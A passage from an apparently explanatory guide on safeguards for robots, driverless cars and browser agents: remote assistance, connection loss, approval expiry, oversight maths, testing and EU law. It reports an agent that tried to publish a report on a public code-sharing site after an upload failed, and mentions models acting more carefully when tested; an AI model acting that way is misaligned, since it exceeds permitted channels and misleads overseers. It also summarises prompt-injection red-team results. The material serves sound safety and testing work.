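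The assistant did not steer the car, but their answer of "no" released it from a safe stop. For questions like this, a person's "no" shouldn't be enough to resume driving if the cameras still show red lights and stop arms. The software could keep the car stopped and send the question to a second assistant.

### Delay and the time to understand a scene

Delay matters far more when a person drives a vehicle remotely than when they answer its requests for help. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Among the companies that responded to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, average delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

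Video delay may become dangerous abruptly. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulated drives with an artificial delay in the camera feed. Lane keeping was robust below 150 milliseconds and collapsed somewhere between 150 and 225. Software did the steering, the delay was constant and there was no other traffic, so the exact threshold probably won't carry over to a human driver on a real network. The sudden collapse is still a reason to set a hard cut-off for delay instead of trusting operators to cope as it grows.

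Delays in the two directions add up. For Motional, the picture takes 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and the reply takes 80. Motional's staff don't drive its cars, but with those delays a remotely driven car would travel 1.7 m at 10 mph, or 5.3 m at 50 km/h, between an event and the earliest possible response, not counting the person's reaction time.

People are much slower than networks. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* reviews experiments on ordinary driving. In one, people needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to reproduce the layout of traffic on a three-lane road, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds. In simulated driving, people took around 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take the wheel. Hurrying them doesn't help much. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study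 in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven.

A canteen robot moving at 1 m/s would cover 12 m while its new operator was still getting their bearings. Takeover is therefore useless as an emergency measure, and the robot has to reach a safe state before it asks for a driver. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a similar order of events for cars. Adapted to the canteen, it looks like this:

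1. The robot stops in a safe state and sends its location, the reason for the request and a picture of what it is holding.
2. The operator looks around through the cameras before the controls unlock.
3. The operator drives slowly, with the distance and force limits still in force.
4. The operator stops the robot and hands control back.
5. The operator watches the robot's first movements before disconnecting.

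### When the connection fails

A lost connection is most dangerous in the situations that call for a remote driver. Suppose a driverless car reaches a construction site that its software can't handle, and a person drives it through remotely. If the link fails halfway, the person can't control the car, and the car's own software is outside the conditions it was designed for. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* calls this an undefined state. It proposes permitting remote driving only where the vehicle can bring itself to an adequate stop without the link. That seems right, because a builder can test the vehicle's stopping ability but can't guarantee a mobile connection.

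Braking hard isn't always an adequate way to stop. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) simulated about 186,000 starting scenes, based on recorded city traffic, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection and braked to a standstill. Any substantial immediate braking produced high rates of rear-end collision. The driver behind can't anticipate the stop, since nothing on the road explains it. The simulation shows that such crashes are plausible but doesn't estimate how often they would happen on real roads.

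Gentler braking gives the driver behind more time but makes the car more likely to hit something ahead or drift out of its lane. One proposal is a "free corridor", a path shown on the operator's screen that the car would follow if it lost its connection to the operator. The operator has to keep this path clear. The corridor must be long enough to avoid hard braking, but a long corridor forces the operator to drive slowly.

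The canteen robot is easier to stop because it moves slowly, but a waiter with a full tray may be walking right behind it. If the way ahead is clear, it should slow down over about a metre and show a light while it does.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the outage caused so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

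Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some lights failed as early as noon, but the company said its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests rose well above their usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

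*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives a less favorable account. It lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city documented at least four. The city concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

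Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. Staffing formulas assume that requests arrive more or less independently, and a power cut makes them arrive together. Suppose the assistants can answer 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive. After 55 minutes, 275 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than 27 minutes. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo hasn't published its own.)

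Waymo's cars kept waiting by default when nobody answered, in some cases at an intersection, which made the backlog worse for everyone else on the road. Aurora instead requires its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds. A Waymo car could have pulled over after a minute, or pulled over before asking its question. The stalled cars were hard to clear afterwards because, as Stanford CIS observes, some were blocking one another.

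Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars need fewer confirmations. Both should help in the next power cut, but neither sets a time limit on unanswered requests, and the next surge may come from an earthquake or a flood. Any fleet needs a trigger based on the whole queue of requests as well as one for each vehicle. If requests from the canteen robots start to pile up, every robot should put down what it is holding, park and accept no new work.

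### When the browser agent's user is away

Operator's watch mode, described earlier, checked that the user was present. After it paused the agent, the user could resume by returning to the page. Watch mode also covered the one remaining example that OpenAI considered truly concerning when it reviewed its prompt-injection tests by hand. But this kind of software can only detect activity, so someone who scrolls the page while talking on the phone counts as present.

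Some steps require the user to take over, most often typing a password or paying. While the user has control, the software should stop sending screenshots and keystrokes to the model, which could otherwise still receive the password or card details. Afterwards, the agent should reread the page, because the user may have changed the basket, signed in to a different account or already finished the purchase. When the task is done, the software should sign the agent out.

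An approval request needs an expiry time, and silence should count as refusal. Without an expiry time, a user may tap "approve" on yesterday's notification after the price of the printer part has risen from $45 to $58, which is still under the cap. Silence would be acceptable as consent only for minor actions that are easy to undo, and those shouldn't need approval anyway.

Refusal also causes problems when a part sells out or a subscription renews. The agent can reduce them by asking early and stating the deadline in the request, for example "This renews at midnight on Friday."

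### Half-finished purchases

Resuming is awkward if the connection drops just after an agent clicks "place order" for a cartridge and the next page never loads. The shop may or may not have received the order, so if the agent clicks again, the user may get two cartridges.

The agent should first check the shop's order history. If the order is there, the agent reports it and continues. If it isn't, the order may be slow to appear, so the agent waits and checks once more. If the order is still missing, the agent leaves the decision to the user. Payment systems can prevent duplicate purchases more cleanly by attaching a unique number to each purchase and refusing to process the same number twice, but an agent that clicks through an ordinary checkout can't add one.

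Many subscription cancellations take several pages, each with an offer to stay. An agent that stops after the second of three pages may leave the user wrongly believing that the subscription has ended. It should report a cancellation only once the account page or a confirmation message shows one.

Before resuming a paused purchase, the software should reload the checkout page and compare the item, seller, total, delivery address and account with what the user approved. An approval covers only that exact purchase, so if anything differs, the old approval is void and the software should ask the user for a new one.

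### Defaults for the two running cases

The time limits below are starting points that a builder would adjust after watching the system at work.

| Agent | Trigger | Time limit | Default action | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen robot | Someone comes too close | None; the robot reacts at once | Protective stop with the load level; after 5 seconds, set the load down if the space is clear | The person is well outside the limit, and the model has new pictures |
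| | Someone presses the emergency stop | None | Category 1 stop | Staff remove the danger, check the gripper and switch the arm on |
| | The arm exceeds a speed or force limit | None | Category 0 stop | A technician finds the cause |
| | A diner doesn't answer about a plate | 20 seconds | Leave the plate and move on | A new request on the next round |
| | A diner withdraws permission | 1 second to begin the exit | Put the plate back and fold the arm | New approval |
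| | The link fails during remote driving | 0.5 seconds | Slow to a halt with the load level | The link is stable, and the operator has looked around again |
| | Requests pile up across the fleet | 1 minute | Set down loads, park and accept no new work | A supervisor clears the queue |
| Browser agent | The user leaves a sensitive page | 5 seconds | Pause | The user returns and presses "resume" |
| | A site needs a password | 10 minutes | End the attempt without signing in | The user signs in, and the agent rereads the page |
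| | Nobody answers a request to buy | 15 minutes | Refuse, and leave the basket unpaid | A new request with the current price |
| | Nobody answers a request to cancel | 1 hour, or the renewal time if sooner | Refuse, and tell the user when the subscription renews | A new request with the current terms |
| | The price or page changes after approval | Check just before the click | Don't click | New approval of the changed order |
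| | The connection drops after "place order" | 2 minutes | Check the order history and don't click again | The order appears, or the user decides |

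## Testing the safeguards and meeting legal requirements

The time limits and defaults in the last table are guesses until somebody tests them. A test has to cover the agent, envelope, checkpoints and reviewers together, because the combination can fail even when each part passes on its own.

### What to measure

Six measures cover most of what an assessor needs:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
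|---|---|
| Violations of each limit | Violations divided by the occasions when a violation was possible, separately for each limit |
| False stops | Safe actions blocked or paused, divided by all safe actions |
| Request rate | Risky actions that triggered an approval request, divided by those that should have |
| Catch rate | Harmful actions that reviewers refused, divided by those they were shown |
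| Response time | Time from the triggering event until the robot stands still or the browser blocks the click, including the slowest cases |
| Safe completion | Tasks completed without any violation, divided by tasks attempted |

For a canteen robot, "no violations in 100 hours" means little without the number of people who came near it, since the robot can't break its distance limit when nobody is around. The assessor also needs a separate instrument, such as a ceiling camera, because if the robot's scanner misses a child, its log won't record a violation.

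Task success alone can make a dangerous robot look good. In the tests with moving hazards described earlier, the unfiltered model completed 62.9% of its tasks but only 29.4% without a collision, so more than half of its successes included one. Counting only violations is also misleading, because a robot that never moves has none. In Agarwal's tests with still obstacles, guarding several parts of the arm increased how often the robot avoided the hazard but didn't finish the task, from 1.5% of episodes to 21.9%. Tests should also record how severe collisions are. In the same tests, the median collision pushed the hazard 148 mm without the filter and 33 mm with it, a difference that a count of collisions would not show.

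An assessor should repeat the measurements on the combined system whenever the model changes. Agarwal sped up the robot's model by trimming its input and halving the number of steps it takes to compute a movement. In one moving-hazard condition, the changes made no significant difference to task success or safe completion without the filter. With the filter on, task success fell by 4.2 percentage points and safe completion by 3.5, which testing the faster model alone would not have revealed.

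### Adding up the layers

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions, and the envelope stops 900 of them. Of the other 100 actions, 92 trigger an approval request, the same share as for Operator. If reviewers refuse 90% of the harmful actions they see, they stop about 83 and approve about nine. The other eight never trigger a request, so about 17 harmful actions go ahead in total. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, like the testers who approved shell commands, about 87 go ahead.

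In general, the number that gets through is

$$N = H\,(1-e)\,(1-rc),$$

where $H$ is the number of harmful actions, $e$ the share the envelope stops, $r$ the request rate and $c$ the catch rate. The formula helps to decide which layer to improve:

| Change | Harmful actions left, 90% catch rate | Harmful actions left, 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 87 |
| Every risky action triggers a request | 10 | 86 |
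| The envelope stops 950 instead of 900 | 9 | 44 |

Better detection of risky actions is nearly worthless if the reviewers approve almost everything. A tighter envelope halves the remaining harm in both columns.

The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, meaning that harmful actions that get past the envelope are as likely as any others to trigger an approval request and are no harder for reviewers to recognise. This assumption fails when one fault affects several layers. If a smear on the canteen robot's camera hides a phone on a plate, the filter doesn't protect the phone, nothing prompts the model to request approval, and the picture sent to the attendant doesn't show the phone. Similarly, a false product name on a shop's page can mislead the browser agent and then appear in the approval request.

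Suppose 20 of the 100 harmful actions that get past the envelope have a cause like this, which defeats both later layers. With a 90% catch rate, about 14 of the other 80 still get through, so the total is about 34, twice the original estimate. The testers' results suggest that such overlap is real, since they caught fewer of the commands that auto mode had missed than they would have if the errors were independent. An assessor can avoid assuming independence by sending test cases through the whole system and measuring each layer only on the cases that reach it.

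### What zero failures prove

A clean test result limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

How strongly a test supports a safeguard depends on whether repeated runs of the same scenario count as independent attempts. In a July 2026 test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios in which a successful attack would steal data, commit fraud or capture a password, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with automated review switched on. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, attacks succeeded 5.83%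 of the time with Codex's own automated reviewer and 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and no reviewer.

If all 720 runs are independent, the upper bound for each Claude model is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario use the same page and the same hostile text, so they will often turn out alike. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is about 4%. Statisticians can express the cases in between with a correlation $\rho$ among the runs of a scenario, which gives an effective sample of

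$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{720}{1 + 9\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, there are about 131 effective runs and the bound is 2.3%. We can't estimate $\rho$ from a test with no successes, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios rather than runs. Agarwal took the equivalent approach for robots, averaging the results within each scene and treating the scenes, not the hundreds of episodes, as the sample.

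The same problem affects the comparison between products. The 5.83% corresponds to 42 successful attempts, which could have come from anywhere from five to 42 scenarios. If they came from only five, two equally secure products would show a difference that one-sided by chance about 6% of the time.

No formula corrects for attacks that differ from the ones tested. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and an attacker who could practise against the current models might do better. The test used Trajectory Labs' own connection to the browser and left out the safeguards built into the companies' browser extensions, so it measures the models and their reviewers better than it does the finished products. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

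Developers can't fairly test a safeguard with the attacks they used to improve it. Anthropic avoided this problem in a two-week pilot with the safety company Apollo Research. Apollo shared the attacks that auto mode had missed, Anthropic strengthened auto mode, and Apollo then tested it on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never received. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Retesting the attacks it had previously caught was worthwhile because a change that stops some attacks can let others through.

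A model may also behave more carefully when a situation looks like a test. This is a reason to enforce limits outside the model, because those limits work the same way in tests and in real use.

### Testing a robot at its limits

A boundary test checks the envelope where it is most likely to fail. For the canteen arm, the required distance at 1.0 m/s was 1.19 m. The tester moves a padded dummy towards the arm at 1.6 m/s and checks that the arm stops before they touch. The test should include the hardest permitted combinations, such as full speed with the heaviest load and worn brakes. Further runs just outside the limit show how many false stops to expect.

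If the loaded arm takes 0.35 seconds to brake instead of the assumed 0.3, the required distance grows from 1.19 to about 1.30 m, and a robot that still uses 1.19 m fails the test. The builder should base the limit on the longest measured braking time, plus a margin, because half of all stops may take longer than a typical one.

The tester should also replace the vision-language-action model with a program that sends the worst commands it can, such as to move at full speed towards the dummy's face. Like the proofs described earlier, the results of this test still hold after a change of model.

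Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to find out whether the robot still reaches a safe state. These are some faults to try, with a dummy in place of a diner and cold water in place of soup:

| Injected fault | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| Someone covers the laser scanner | The arm stops as if a person were close |
| The camera keeps sending the same picture | The software notices the old picture within a set time and stops or slows the arm |
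| The computer that runs the safety filter freezes | The fallback controller takes over |
| The power fails while the gripper holds a pan | The brakes engage and the gripper stays closed |
| The network fails during remote driving, then returns | The robot halts with its load level and does not set off again by itself |
| A cable fault blocks one of the two emergency-stop signals | The other signal stops the arm, and the arm will not restart until someone repairs the fault |

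Agarwal's simulations tested something close to the frozen camera by delaying updates to the hazard's position. The filter normally updated the position every five control steps, or four times a second. Collisions stayed between 23% and 25% of episodes when updates slowed to once a second. With four seconds between updates, they rose to 30%, about the same as if the filter had never updated the position.

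The one-second figure is not reassuring for a canteen, because people walk much faster than the simulated hazard moved. The hazard travelled 50 mm in a second, a distance that someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers in about 0.03 seconds. The size of the position error is a better guide than the age of the estimate. When Agarwal froze the estimate and moved the hazard away from it, the filter kept 82% of its benefit at 25 mm but only 28% at 50 mm.

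The browser agent needs equivalent tests, which cost less because they can't damage equipment. The tester can raise the price of the printer part after the user has approved it, present the same payment mandate three times, let an approval expire, or cut the connection just after the agent clicks "place order". Each test should end in the default the builder chose for that case.

### Releasing an agent in stages

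Even a thorough test leaves out things that happen in a real canteen, so it makes sense to expose people to the robot gradually:

1. The robot works in simulation, then in an empty canteen with dummies and injected faults.
2. Its software runs during lunch and records what it would do, while staff clear the tables.
3. The robot clears a few tables after the rush, with an attendant beside it who holds a stop button.
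4. It works through lunch at reduced speed.
5. It works at normal speed, and other canteens follow one at a time.

The builder should decide before each stage what result would allow the next one. By the rule of three, if the robot completes $n$ independent encounters without a violation, its violation rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that it violates its distance limit in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters therefore takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation, or five days if 600 people a day come near it. But encounters with the same regulars at the same tables may not be independent, and five days may not include a wet floor or a school group. If only the days are independent, even 50 days without a violation are compatible with a violation on about 6% of days. A serious violation should send the robot back a stage, and a new model or a new type of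 floor should restart the count.

Browser agents can be given access in similar stages. The agent first fills baskets with no means of payment, then gets a $10 card, and later a $60 one. Anthropic tried auto mode on its own staff before making it a default, and at first left it optional for Enterprise customers. Internal use produced cases that testers might not have thought of. For example, when a report failed to upload to a company drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

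### European law on robots

Many of these robot tests will soon have legal weight in Europe. The EU Machinery Regulation, which EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, publishes in full, applies from 20 January 2027. Shops may go on selling individual machines that a manufacturer placed on the market under the previous rules before that date. For an autonomous machine like the canteen robot, the requirements include the following:

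- **An operating envelope.** The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- **Safe failure.** Faults in the hardware or logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and neither must an interruption of power or communications. The machine must not drop or throw what it is holding.
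- **Detection of people.** A mobile machine needs an enclosed zone, sensors that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment.
- **Tests and records.** Users must be able to test the safety functions where this applies. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer has to make sure that the data is kept for a year.

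The regulation also limits remote supervision of robots. Where a supervisory function is relevant, it may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine must not run when the function is off. Designers must also avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. This counts against having one attendant watch ten camera feeds all day, though the regulation sets no maximum number of robots per supervisor.

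Safety components may use a learned model, but an outside body must assess those with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A builder who uses the model only to choose plates and a conventional scanner to stop the arm may avoid this assessment for the stopping function. This design is also easier to test.

Manufacturers often show compliance by following harmonised standards, which create a presumption that a product meets the law. This route isn't fully ready for AI. Draft minutes of an EU expert group from April 2026, available from IBF Solutions (2026), describe a review of about 670 existing standards, with restrictions to be added where needed for new requirements such as AI safety. A robot that meets an older standard may therefore still need separate evidence for its AI.

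### Article 14 and its dates

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires human oversight only for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override the system's decisions, and stop it in a safe state.

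The article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" but sets no minimum catch rate. A company whose reviewers approve 86% of dangerous actions would struggle to show that its oversight is effective. Testing reviewers with planted errors would give the company better evidence for an inspector than a screenshot of an approval button.

An amending law, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties and took most machinery out of their direct reach. The main dates are now:

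| Date | What applies | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Makers of robots and other machines |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 | High-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as in employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 | High-risk AI in certain regulated products, not including machinery |
| By 2 August 2028 | Matching AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | High-risk AI in machinery |

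Article 14 will therefore not bind the canteen robot directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Meanwhile, the robot's maker still has to meet the rules on faults, movement and supervision from January 2027, a date the postponement did not change.

### Robots that balance

A canteen that wanted a walking robot would have less guidance to follow, because the main industrial standards don't address the risk of the robot falling when it loses power. In setting out the case for a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, says that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that actively balance, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not address industrial sites.

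The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap for industry. ISO lists it as a committee draft under review, so its requirements may still change. A related European project began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body. Because the draft covers industrial environments, it would offer useful ideas for a canteen open to the public, but meeting it would not by itself prove that a robot is safe there. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a guide to five planned ISO safety texts for humanoid and legged mobile robots found that none had yet been published. The Machinery Regulation will still apply to such robots, so without these standards their makers will have to justify more of the design themselves.

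To speed up standard-setting, China's industry ministry published a draft plan in August 2026 to write at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028. They would cover areas including capability testing, applications and safety governance. The public could comment until 23 September, as Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports. The plan itself does not set a speed or force limit.

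The first six national standards have since appeared and take effect on 1 April 2027. According to a Beijing Daily (2026) interview with one of the people who drafted them, the recommended top speed near people is 0.5 m/s, and a robot should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm. One of the six standards describes a shared simulation platform, so that different companies can run the same tests. The speed limit helps, but the canteen arm needed a distance of about 0.79 m even at that speed. The grasping figure measures task success and doesn't include how often the robot hit something on the way.

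### What binds a browser agent

Neither Article 14 nor the Machinery Regulation requires a browser agent to ask for approval before it buys a printer part. The agent is not a machine, and ordinary shopping isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. That list includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. If a company used the same agent to open job applications and reject candidates, Article 14 could apply from December 2027. Whether it applies depends on how the agent is used, so a company that approves a general-purpose agent for shopping should check again before staff use it for recruitment.

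A lighter duty covers every AI system. Companies that provide AI systems or use them professionally must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning their understanding of the systems they work with. The July 2026 amendment softened this duty, and companies do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Training staff to recognise bad approval requests would be a sensible way to meet the duty, but the law doesn't require companies to measure how many of those requests staff catch.

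Data protection law also applies when an agent handles personal data, and ordinary contract and consumer law governs its purchases. These laws can help settle who pays after an agent leaks an address or orders the wrong item, but they largely leave the agent's developer and user to choose the spending cap, permitted sites and checkpoints.
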